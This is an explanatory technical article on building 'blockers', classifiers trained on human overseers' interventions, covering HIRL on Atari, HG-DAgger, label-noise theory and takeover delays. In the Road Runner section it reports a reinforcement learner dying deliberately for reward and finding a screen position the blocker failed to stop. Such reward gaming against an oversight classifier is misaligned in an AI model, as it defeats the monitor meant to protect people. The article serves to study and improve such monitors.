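# Training safety classifiers on human takeovers: late, inconsistent and biased labels

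## How human interventions become training labels for a blocker

A blocker is a classifier that checks the actions of an automated system, such as a car, a robot or a program that learns a game by playing it, and stops those it scores as dangerous. One way to build a blocker is to copy people who already do the job. Companies that test self-driving cars put a trained person in the driver's seat, and robotics laboratories have an operator stand by with a remote control. These people are called overseers. An intervention is any act by which an overseer blocks an action, stops the system or takes control of it.

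When a human overseer intervenes to prevent harm, the intervention can also serve as a training label. If a computer logs what the system was doing at each moment and when the overseer intervened, each moment can be labeled as one the overseer allowed or one they stopped. A classifier can learn to tell the two apart and relieve the overseer, who is expensive and slow and gets tired. The method is attractive because the labels are almost free, but it wrongly assumes that overseers intervene whenever there is danger and only then.

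### From a record to a dataset

Most of the vocabulary comes from the study of sequential decisions. An agent, the system that acts, observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and then observes what happens next. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is now usually a neural network. In the simplest case that the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the observation contains all the relevant information about the environment, so the policy is a function π that turns a state *s* into an action *a* = π(*s*).

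Engineers obtain a policy in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. In imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's action in each state from records of what the expert did. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is known to compound its errors, because small mistakes lead the agent into states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes.

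A blocker has an easier task than either kind of policy, since it only has to make a yes-or-no decision. Each row of its training set holds a state, the action the agent proposed or took there, and an intervention label, which is 1 ("dangerous") if the overseer intervened and 0 ("safe") if not. The network reads the state and the action and returns a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy, which adds −ln(score) for every moment labelled dangerous and −ln(1 − score) for every moment labelled safe. A moment labelled dangerous adds about 0.1 if it scores 0.9 and 2.3 if it scores 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most.

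Given enough data, the score that minimizes this total is the share of similar moments at which the overseer intervened. The score therefore estimates how likely the overseer was to intervene rather than how likely harm was, which no column of the training set records.

Somebody must then pick a cut-off, the score above which the blocker stops the action. A low cut-off makes the blocker stop more safe actions (false alarms), while a high one makes it let more dangerous actions through (misses).

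### The 2017 scheme

The clearest worked example is Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), which Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested on Atari video games in *Trial without Error* (2017). An agent that builds no predictive model of its environment learns to avoid a disaster only after causing it or a similar one, which is unacceptable when the disaster is a car running someone over. HIRL therefore places a person between the agent and the environment at first, then replaces the person with a blocker.

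In the human oversight phase, a fresh agent begins to play. At every step, the overseer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action before the game carries it out. The overseer allows acceptable actions but blocks catastrophic ones, replacing each with a safe action. The agent then receives a penalty instead of the reward it would have earned, which discourages it from proposing the blocked action again. The software stores each state and proposed action with a label for whether the overseer blocked it. Two of the four authors, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, were the overseers. The work took 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up.

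With the game paused, Saunders and colleagues then trained the blocker, a convolutional neural network (a type suited to images), on the stored frames. They cared far more about misses than false alarms, because a false alarm only blocks a harmless move, while a miss allows the event the scheme is meant to prevent. So they favoured a low cut-off for blocking. It starts very low, which produces many false alarms, and is raised only until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game.

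In the blocker oversight phase, the network replaces the person and is never removed. The game returns to normal speed, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours.

Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the authors stipulated one for each game.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result under the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The move "up" | No catastrophes |
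| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, so the zeros are meaningful. But the games were favourable tests, because every catastrophe was "locally avoidable" in the paper's terms, meaning that a correct move at the last moment averts it. The overseer only had to recognise that the next move was bad, which took no foresight or skill at the game.

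Saunders and colleagues tested whether penalties alone would be enough by training a comparison agent that received the penalties but was never blocked. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, but its rate never seemed to settle at zero. In Pong they traced this to forgetting. Once an agent learns to avoid the bottom of the screen, it stops having experiences there, and its network gradually forgets to avoid it. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When they froze the agent's learning and removed the randomness from its choices, it stopped attempting catastrophic moves. A blocker with fixed weights does not forget in this way. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had never overseen, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

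The human time needed for labelling is the time per label multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the blocker. For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The number of observations per catastrophe was only that low because the agent was a beginner and often made mistakes. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, the number rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

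The conference version of *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) leaves out Road Runner and reports about 40,000 labelled frames of Space Invaders in four hours. It estimates that watching all 5 million training frames would take 125 hours, though at the stated rate it would take 500. Later work aimed to reduce this oversight time. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) added a learned model of the environment. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) also paired blocking with a model-based learner, and used several networks to imitate the human's decisions, where HIRL had used one.

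A training set may hold twenty thousand frames but only about 120 dangerous ones. If a dozen of those 120 are mislabeled, a tenth of the blocker's examples of danger are wrong.

The agent's behaviour also affects which frames the training set contains. In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that waiting for it to do so would have taken 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

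### Twenty minutes of corrections

The Road Runner experiment failed at first but gave the most instructive result. The player controls a bird that a coyote chases. Reinforcement learners tend to find the perverse strategy of dying at exactly the right time on Level 1 so that they can repeat part of the level, where points come more easily than on Level 2. The blocker was supposed to rule this out by preventing every death on Level 1.

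With an early version of the blocker, deaths were rare for most of the run, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the blocker was still stopping the usual form of the trick, but the agent had found another, running along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waiting there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the network failed because this position looks unlike the others.

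They then searched the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting those they found, and retrained the network. The average death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. Without oversight, it was one in 200. The first blocker, which took 4.5 hours of human attention, had therefore cut the death rate by a factor of 2.5, and the rate fell by another factor of 20 after the 20 minutes of corrections.

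A few labels could matter so much because an agent that gains from dying will explore at random, eventually try whatever deaths the blocker lets through, and repeat the ones that increase its reward. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of ordinary frames can still fail nearly all the time once the agent keeps returning to the remaining 0.1%. At the least, the episode shows that attentive people who had designed the experiment and were working in slow motion still made labeling mistakes worth correcting.

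This does not show that the corrections caused the twentyfold drop. Nobody retrained the same network on the uncorrected labels for comparison. Two networks that start from different random weights will have different blind spots, even with identical data. The agent also found the top right corner by chance and might have missed it on a second run. The average combines a long stretch with few deaths and one with many, so it depends on when, if ever, the agent finds its trick. Saunders and colleagues also do not report how many labels they changed or in which direction.

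If the blocker failed because the corner looked unfamiliar, it lacked examples, and correcting labels adds none. Relabeling makes sense if the training set already contained some frames from the top of the screen with the wrong label, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did.

According to an appendix, the authors cleaned the labels for Space Invaders as well as Road Runner, so one of the two perfect scores also relies on corrected data. Besides reviewing episodes, they looked for single frames where the blocker disagreed with the label. This finds slips quickly, but it misses mistakes the overseer made consistently, because the blocker learns those mistakes and agrees with the labels.

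### Taking over a system in motion

HIRL's overseer judges one proposed action at a time, and the game pauses until the overseer decides. In driving and most robotics, the overseer instead watches a system that is already moving. If it goes wrong, the overseer performs a takeover, an intervention in which they take control and steer for a time.

The standard scheme of this kind is HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" variant of an older imitation-learning method called DAgger. In DAgger, the learner and the expert share control through a weighted random choice at each step of whose action the vehicle executes, and the expert's choices become training data. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) objects that people steer badly when the car follows their steering only some of the time. In its version, the learner drives until the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The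 human then takes sole control and hands it back once the car is in a safe state. Only the human's actions during these recoveries are added to the learner's training set.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that wove between simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions or road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to prove much. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later used a multi-robot version of the scheme to prepare the policies that fleets of up to 96 robots then improved from their own experience.

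HG-DAgger also uses takeovers to estimate danger. The learner is a set of networks, and the spread of their outputs measures its doubt. The software logs the doubt at each takeover, and the average over the last quarter of the log becomes the cut-off between safe and unsafe states. In simulation, collisions were twelve times as frequent when the car started on the unsafe side of the cut-off. The cut-off depends on when people chose to grab the wheel, and Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that the method does not suit domains where the human cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

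Reaction time matters much more in driving than in HIRL. In Pong, an overseer could spend 0.8 seconds on a frame and still label the right one. A car at 15 metres per second covers 12 metres in that time, so the driver takes over in a later state than the one in which things went wrong. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) lists this delay among the obvious limits of learning from takeovers, along with the need for an expert who watches constantly. Asked about HIRL in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders named self-driving as a case where a safety driver may struggle to notice trouble and intervene in time.

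A takeover also doesn't single out a particular action. The overseer objected to how things were going, so someone has to decide how many of the preceding moments to label "dangerous". *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) starts from an earlier approach, which is to label a short window just before the takeover. That is reasonable if people react promptly. If they react late, the window can cover a near-crash but miss the swerve that led to it.

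When a driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done otherwise. A blocked action in HIRL never runs either, but the overseer only had to predict one step of a simple game. The driver has to predict several seconds of behaviour by the car and other road users. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, and one said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

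Simulation can partly show what would have happened without a takeover. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) studied every disengagement, meaning each time the autonomous mode switched off, in 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators in 2019. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor record from just before the disengagement and simulated what the car would have done had the autonomous mode stayed on. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they replaced that path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.

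In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulated car touched nothing. However, Waymo was assessing its own cars, with models that allow each road user only one response, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". The absence of contact is also a lenient standard, since near misses meet it. Still, Schwall and colleagues report that only a tiny fraction of disengagements were related to safety. Labelling every disengagement in that log "dangerous" would produce a dataset made up almost entirely of false alarms. Some entries in such a log may also not come from a person. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) separates disengagements that the driver starts from those that the vehicle starts when it detects a fault, and only the former reflect an overseer's judgement.

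### Four errors in the record

Lateness is the error that researchers mention most. The delay is the time between the onset of a danger, which is the first moment it exists and someone could recognise it, and the intervention. Zhu and colleagues found that delays arose on their own when a human expert supervised their agent. Sometimes the expert did not react in time. At other times the expert saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover, and in some cases took control too late to prevent a crash. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe intervention signals in robot manipulation as often delayed and inconsistent across time and states. A late label teaches the blocker to recognise danger when little time remains to avert it.

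The log does not record when an overseer's attention lapses. If the overseer misses a danger, the log shows no intervention, whether the danger passes or harm occurs, and the classifier learns to treat that stretch as safe. Zhu and colleagues expect experts to trust the policy more as it improves. If so, overseers will be least attentive late in training, when failures are rare and each recorded one is most useful.

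Overseers also differ in their threshold, the amount of danger or error they tolerate before they act. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the expert adds up the errors over a recent window and intervenes when the sum passes a personal limit. One driver interviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter took over quickly in corners that the car could probably have managed, because it did not drive as that person would. A driver with a higher threshold would have let the car continue. If the two drivers' records are pooled, the same corner appears under both labels, and the blocker learns a compromise between their thresholds.

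Finally, people intervene for reasons other than safety. Tesla drivers told Nordhoff and De Winter that they switched the system off because they were in a hurry or felt like driving. One did so near a woman with a dog, expecting no collision but afraid that the car would make an embarrassing turn in front of her. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. A stalled robot arm is seldom a hazard, but the log marks the moment the same way it would mark an imminent collision, so a blocker trained on that log will learn to stop actions that are merely slow.

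## How each kind of label error changes what the blocker learns

Theory from the study of label noise, or wrong labels in training data, lets an engineer predict much of the damage from bad labels before collecting any data. For a blocker, which examples are mislabeled matters more than how many. A blocker can learn to rank dangers correctly even when most of the "dangerous" labels are mistakes, but a few wrong labels in a thousand can also make it fail on every hazard.

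### Errors that fall at random

In the simplest model, each label flips by chance, and the chance depends only on whether the moment was truly dangerous. Let *p* be the true probability that a moment is dangerous, *a* the share of dangerous moments labelled safe, and *b* the share of safe moments labelled dangerous. A moment can get the label "dangerous" because it was dangerous and the overseer caught it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*p*, or because it was safe and the overseer intervened anyway, which has probability *b*(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives the rate that the blocker's score estimates:

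observed rate = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

The standard analysis of this model is in *Learning with Noisy Labels* by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013). Suppose an overseer misses 40% of dangerous moments and intervenes in 1% of safe ones, so that *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.01. The overseer then intervenes at a rate of 0.01 + 0.59*p*, where *p* is the true probability of danger. This rate is 0.01 when a moment is certainly safe, 0.60 when it is certainly dangerous, and (1 − *a* + *b*)/2 = 0.305 when the odds are even. A blocker that learns these rates and keeps a cut-off of 0.5 therefore acts only when *p* exceeds 0.83. Lowering the cut-off to 0.305 makes it act whenever danger is more likely than not, and *Learning with Noisy Labels* proves that this correction recovers the best classifier for the true labels.

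The repair works when *a* + *b* is below 1 because the observed rate then rises in a straight line with *p*. More dangerous situations therefore have higher observed rates, and the noise compresses the scores without changing their order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the same point using the ROC curve, which plots the dangers caught against the false alarms at every possible cut-off. Ideal classifiers for the noisy and the clean labels have the same curve, and the only difficulty is choosing a point on it. If *a* + *b* equals 1, the observed rate is the same for every *p*, so the labels carry no information. Above 1, the observed rate falls as *p* rises, and the blocker ranks situations backwards.

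A blocker usually needs a cut-off far below 0.5, as in HIRL. To block every action with at least a 5% chance of harm, the engineer in this example would set the cut-off at 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.05, or about 0.04.

When errors are random, wrong "dangerous" labels can outnumber correct ones without spoiling the ranking. In a record of 20,000 frames, 120 of them dangerous, an overseer with the same error rates correctly marks 72 dangerous frames and wrongly marks about 199 safe ones, so nearly three quarters of the "dangerous" labels are mistakes. But the mistakes are spread thinly over all the safe frames, while the 72 correct labels cluster in similar situations.

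Learning from noisy labels takes more data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys the guarantees for the case where both kinds of label flip at the same rate η. The number of examples that is enough to reach a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². By that formula, a flip rate of 20% calls for 2.8 times as many examples as clean labels, and a rate of 40% for 25 times as many. This is a serious problem for a blocker because dangerous examples are scarce.

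Random noise also leaves test results usable. A classifier with true error rate *R* disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)*R*, where η is the noise rate. With η at 20%, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26%. The noise makes both classifiers look worse than they are but doesn't change which one ranks higher. If some available classifier makes no errors, its disagreement rate equals η, so an engineer can estimate the noise rate from the noisy data.

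Engineers can also correct for the noise during training. Natarajan and colleagues give two methods. The first rewrites the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that its average over the random flips equals the loss on clean labels. The second weights mistakes on the two classes differently, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off. On an artificial dataset, both methods exceeded 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. The second method has a single weight to tune, so the engineer doesn't need to know *a* and *b* in advance.

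Neural networks can tolerate even more wrong labels when there are many classes. In *Who Said What* (2017), a network learned a ten-class task from 50,000 examples. Its test error was 2.29% with half the labels changed at random to one of the other nine classes, and 8.23% with 80% changed. Even with 80% changed, the network could learn the correct class because that class still got 20% of the labels, while each wrong class got only about 9%. A blocker has just two classes, so if 80% of its labels were wrong, it would learn to block what it should allow and allow what it should block.

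### Errors that depend on the situation

Overseers' mistakes depend on the situation. They overlook hazards that are hard to see and intervene needlessly in situations that annoy them. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) calls this instance-dependent noise and gives medical image diagnosis as the typical case, because poor or difficult images are more likely to be mislabeled.

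The formula survives with a small change. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let *a* and *b* vary with the situation *x*, which gives

observed rate at *x* = (1 − *a*(*x*))*p*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))

Each situation now has its own straight line, so the ranking can change even if *a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) is below 1 everywhere.

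Suppose a warehouse robot meets two kinds of hazard. Overseers miss 10% of dangerous encounters with people, who are easy to see, and 90% of dangerous encounters with cables on the floor. They also intervene in 1% of safe encounters of each kind. An encounter with a person that has a 30% chance of harm then has an observed intervention rate of 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.3 = 0.277. An encounter with a cable that has an 80% chance of harm has a rate of 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.082. The blocker therefore learns to rate the cable encounter as much safer. A cut-off low enough to block the cable encounter would also stop the robot at every encounter with a person that had more than an 8% chance of harm.

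If the engineer knew the miss rate for cables, they could use the formula to calculate the true danger. But the record contains only the observed rate, 0.082, which is equally consistent with a mild danger under an attentive overseer and a grave danger under an inattentive one. Another million frames from the same overseers would make the estimate of the observed rate more precise but wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations.

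Two theoretical results quantify this limit. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that the worst-case error has a floor proportional to the average noise rate, whatever the learning method. It concludes that besides noisy samples, the learner needs either some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures how much signal the noisy labels carry about the right answer in each situation. This signal drops to zero wherever the best guess from the noisy labels differs from the best guess from the true ones, as it does for the cable, whose true probability is above one half but whose observed rate is below. If a share ε of all moments has little or no signal, then with two classes, any method will in the worst case err on at least ε/2 more of all moments than the ideal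 classifier does, however large the dataset. For ε = 10%, that is at least five extra errors in every hundred decisions.

The same paper shows that, in the worst case, a learner that ignores label noise does almost as well as any learner can, so a cleverer training method may gain little. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier on top of a pretrained image model, with no correction for noise, and achieved the best results to date on CIFAR-N, a benchmark of images with human labelling errors. Because the theoretical bounds are for the worst case, a method that uses real knowledge of how overseers err can beat them, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the labels.

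Label noise that varies by situation can harm a blocker even when it doesn't affect an ordinary classifier. Suppose that in each situation both kinds of label flip at the same rate *f*(*x*), which is always below one half. Menon and colleagues show that true probabilities above one half then stay above it and those below stay below, so a classifier that decides at even odds is unaffected, given enough data. Any other cut-off *t* must be corrected to *t* + *f*(*x*)(1 − 2*t*), which depends on the local flip rate. A blocker meant to act at a 5% chance of harm needs a cut-off of 0.059 where overseers err 1% of the time and 0.23 where they err 20% of the time, so no single cut-off is right for both.

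However, Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking survives if the errors concentrate on borderline cases and fade as a situation becomes clearly safe or clearly dangerous. Their proof also requires that the miss rate minus the false alarm rate never rises as the danger grows. In a test with handwritten sixes and sevens, they flipped about 39% of the training labels, mostly on digits that were hard to tell apart, and a method designed for such noise still classified 88% of clean test digits correctly. An overseer who is inconsistent only on close calls would produce errors like these. The result doesn't cover a late overseer, who would mislabel the first second of even an obvious hazard.

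*Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues, 2024) studies labels whose error rate changes over a sequence, and finds that corrections built for a constant rate underperform. It also argues that neighbouring moments labelled together tend to be wrong together. Its method learns the error rate as a function of time, but assumes that, once the true label is known, the rate doesn't depend on what the situation looks like. Takeover records violate that assumption, and their errors also depend on the time since onset, which the log doesn't contain.

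*Q-OIL* adds that the current state and action may not be enough to explain an intervention. The robot's action fell short of the best available one by nearly the same amount whether or not people took over. Progress over the preceding steps distinguished the two cases much better. A blocker given only the current state and action therefore can't reproduce the overseer's rule, and will learn the average of that rule over the recorded histories.

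These problems can arise without bad faith. Diochnos discusses a hostile labeller who may choose the label only when a coin toss allows it. If some available classifier is perfect, learning from this labeller by minimizing disagreements is no harder than learning from random flips at the same rate, because the coin toss keeps the labeller from concentrating errors where they would do the most damage. A conscientious overseer who always misses cables does concentrate errors, in the cases that involve cables.

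Experiments on language models mostly agree with the theory. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models still performed well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the correct answers in their training data. Errors from the models' own earlier output did more harm than random errors in data of similar accuracy. *SIMIT* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that learn from their own outputs, where errors that coincide with a model's existing failures reinforce them. Overseers' labels could similarly reinforce an existing blocker's failures if overseers pay less attention when it doesn't intervene, because their labels would then be wrong in the same cases as the blocker.

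An experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to contradict this. It trained models on ratings from an ordered scale, and a systematic shift in the ratings barely affected performance on clean data, while random corruption steadily reduced it. A consistent shift does little harm because it leaves the order of the ratings largely intact, as an unusually cautious overseer might. Biases are harmful when they move some situations up the ranking and others down.

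A powerful network might also avoid copying some of its supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. The paper warns against relying on this, since future models may be very good at imitating people. Its experiments with easily imitated errors also show that the structure of the mistakes matters as well as their number, and a fixed delay is among the easiest errors to imitate.

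### Ten decisions a second

A small example shows how late labels differ from random label noise. A robot decides what to do ten times a second. A hazard becomes visible at 0 s, and the robot collides at 3.0 s unless it is stopped before 2.0 s. A blocker could therefore prevent the collision at any of 20 decisions, from 0.0 to 1.9 s. For simplicity, the hazard unfolds the same way every time, and the blocker imitates its labels perfectly.

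If the overseer always takes over at 1.5 s, the 15 decisions from 0.0 to 1.4 s are recorded as safe. The blocker learns to act at 1.5 s, with 0.5 s to spare. This works, but waiting uses up three quarters of the available time, and a slippery floor or a slow processor could use up the rest.

Those 15 wrong labels give a miss rate of 75% over the 20 useful decisions. If misses occurred at random at the same rate, with no false alarms, each decision would score 0.25, and a cut-off of 0.2 would stop the robot at 0 s. With the late overseer, the first 15 decisions score 0, the same as ordinary safe operation, and the score jumps to 1 at 1.5 s. Any cut-off low enough to catch the hazard before then would also stop the robot during ordinary safe operation.

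Real delays vary, which helps somewhat. If one takeover in ten comes at 0.5 s, the blocker scores the decision at that moment 0.1, and a cut-off just below 0.1 lets it act as early as the quickest recorded takeover. But that cut-off also makes it stop the robot in every harmless situation where people intervene one time in ten.

If the overseer always takes over at 2.2 s, they may still steer around the hazard, so the run can end without harm and the log shows nothing wrong. A blocker that learns this timing can only stop the robot, and it will always do so 0.2 s too late. If such a hazard occurs once in ten minutes, the 22 decisions wrongly labelled safe are less than 0.4% of the 6,000 in the record.

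The usual check on held-out labels, the part of the record kept out of training, will not reveal the problem because the same overseer was just as late there. The useless blocker gets a perfect score, while a much better one that acted from 0.5 s onward would be marked down for 17 false alarms, one for each decision from 0.5 to 2.1 s. A consistent delay therefore puts the worse classifier ahead, whereas random noise lowers both scores without changing their order.

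Published results can have this weakness too. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) trained a failure detector for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. Adding labels derived from operators' takeovers to hand-made ones raised the detector's average precision on held-out runs from 0.38 to 0.82. Average precision measures how well the detector ranks failures above normal operation. They caution that the test labels also came from interventions, so the score measures agreement with when the operator stepped in rather than with an independent notion of failure.

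The sharp deadline in the example is a simplification, but in driving a few tenths of a second can matter nearly as much. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses an automatic trigger to hand control to an expert driver when a collision threatens. When the takeover was delayed by 0.3 s, the rate of collisions with the road user that had set off the trigger rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier than the default brought no clear improvement, so delay does little harm until the last chance to act is near.

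Late labels also change which danger the system learns about. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that drifts off its path and an expert who takes over just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. They found that learning from delayed interventions was less effective overall, although they had considered whether the delays might act as noise that makes a policy more robust.

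One remedy for late labels is to move the start of the danger label back in time, but the shift can be too large. If the true delay is 1.5 s and the engineer moves the label back by 2.5 s, the label starts at −1.0 s. The 15 early decisions are now labeled correctly, but 10 harmless ones, from −1.0 to −0.1 s, are labeled dangerous before any hazard is visible. If those ten look like any other moment, they are outnumbered by thousands of similar safe frames and barely raise the blocker's scores. But if most hazards arise near doorways, all ten show the robot approaching a doorway, and the blocker learns to stop the robot there.

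### Which errors a cut-off can repair

Lapses of attention are the label errors closest to random noise. If an overseer is equally likely to look away at any moment, *a* rises by the same amount everywhere, and a lower cut-off compensates for it. But if attention drops during long uneventful stretches, the hazards typical of those stretches have the same problem as the cables.

When overseers intervene at different levels of danger, pooling their labels still preserves the ranking of situations, provided that they agree on which situations are worse and watch the same mix of them. The share of overseers who intervene then rises with the danger. But if the most cautious overseer works the night shift, night situations will draw more interventions than equally dangerous daytime ones, and the blocker will learn to treat darkness as a sign of danger.

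When people take over for reasons other than safety, harmless situations move up the blocker's risk ranking. If people take over from a stalled but harmless robot arm 30% of the time, the stall scores 0.30. A situation that is always dangerous, but where people miss the danger 75% of the time, scores only 0.25, so any cut-off low enough to catch it also stops the stalled arm.

| Error | Direction | Random? | Can a cut-off repair it? |
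|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | Misses in the first moments of a hazard | No, it always affects the earliest moments | Only back to the quickest takeovers on record, at the cost of more false alarms |
| Lapses of attention | Misses, often of a whole hazard | Only if attention does not depend on the situation | Yes if random, otherwise no |
| Different thresholds | Misses from tolerant overseers, false alarms from cautious ones | No, it depends on the person | Yes, if overseers rank dangers alike and watch the same mix of situations |
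| Reasons other than safety | False alarms | No, they cluster in situations such as stalls | No |

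## Measuring how late human interventions come

To correct late labels, an engineer has to know how late they are. Average delays in driving studies range from under one second to almost twenty, so engineers can't rely on a published figure and have to measure the delay of their own overseers. An ordinary log isn't enough, because it records when the overseer took control but not when the danger began.

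Even the time of the takeover is slightly uncertain. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from driver-assistance systems on real roads and reviewed 6,206 of them by hand. When the driver braked or steered, the first movement came before the logged switch-off in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, but the order depends on the car, because pressing the accelerator ends the automation in some cars and only overrides it in others. If the log stores pedal and steering signals, the first movement is the better timestamp.

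### The parts of a delay

An overseer has to notice that something is happening, understand what it means, decide to intervene, and move a hand or foot. The equipment adds lag at both ends:

delay = display lag + noticing + understanding + deciding + moving + control lag

Display lag is zero for someone sitting in the car. Control lag adds to the measured delay only if the log records the takeover when the machine responds, not when the overseer moves. The human parts of the delay also overlap, since a driver can reach for the brake while still deciding whether to press it.

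Two studies of the same drivers could report different delays because studies end the takeover time at different points. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 papers and found that some end it when the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others at the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

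The parts of the delay also have different causes. According to *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation were quicker to look back at the road and switch modes after an alert. But awareness did little to help explain takeover time itself, so a driver who looks back quickly may still be slow to take over.

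When the overseer is remote, the equipment can cause much of the delay. In a test of remote driving over a mobile network, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the network and steering system together could delay a steering command by up to 750 milliseconds, on top of any lag in the video. It concluded that the system was safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, the car travels about 4 metres in 750 milliseconds.

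Remote drivers cope better with a small, steady lag than with a highly variable one, according to earlier work cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). A steady lag is also easier to correct in labels, because the engineer can subtract the same amount from every timestamp. With a variable lag, the software has to record which video frame the overseer was seeing at each takeover.

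A video link may also slow the human parts of an intervention. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), 57.9% of the remote drivers found braking challenging, partly because they had trouble judging distance and speed. A remote overseer who misjudges distance may also be slow to recognise a danger, though these participants were driving, not supervising.

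### Responses to an alarm

The largest body of evidence on delay comes from experiments in which an automated car asks the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 experimental conditions. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Conditions with longer averages also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so slow overseers are likely to be unpredictable too.

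Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Their 26 participants supervised a simulated car at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, as Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports. Participants with a secondary task took longer, and their times varied more. Requests to take over came every 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, so even the slowest participants had reason to expect one. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for the full range of times rather than the average.

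Professional test drivers are closer to the overseers who produce intervention labels. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. After system failures, drivers took control in 0.83 seconds on average at Google (165 cases) and 0.84 at Mercedes-Benz (487 cases). The standard deviations were 0.53 seconds at Google and 0.90 at Mercedes-Benz, where the spread was about as large as the average.

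California's rule measures the delay from when the car alerts the driver, so these figures leave out the time needed to notice a fault. That time may be the longest part of the delay for an overseer who gets no alarm. The same limitation affects most of the experiments. Only 34 of Zhang and colleagues' 520 conditions had no takeover request.

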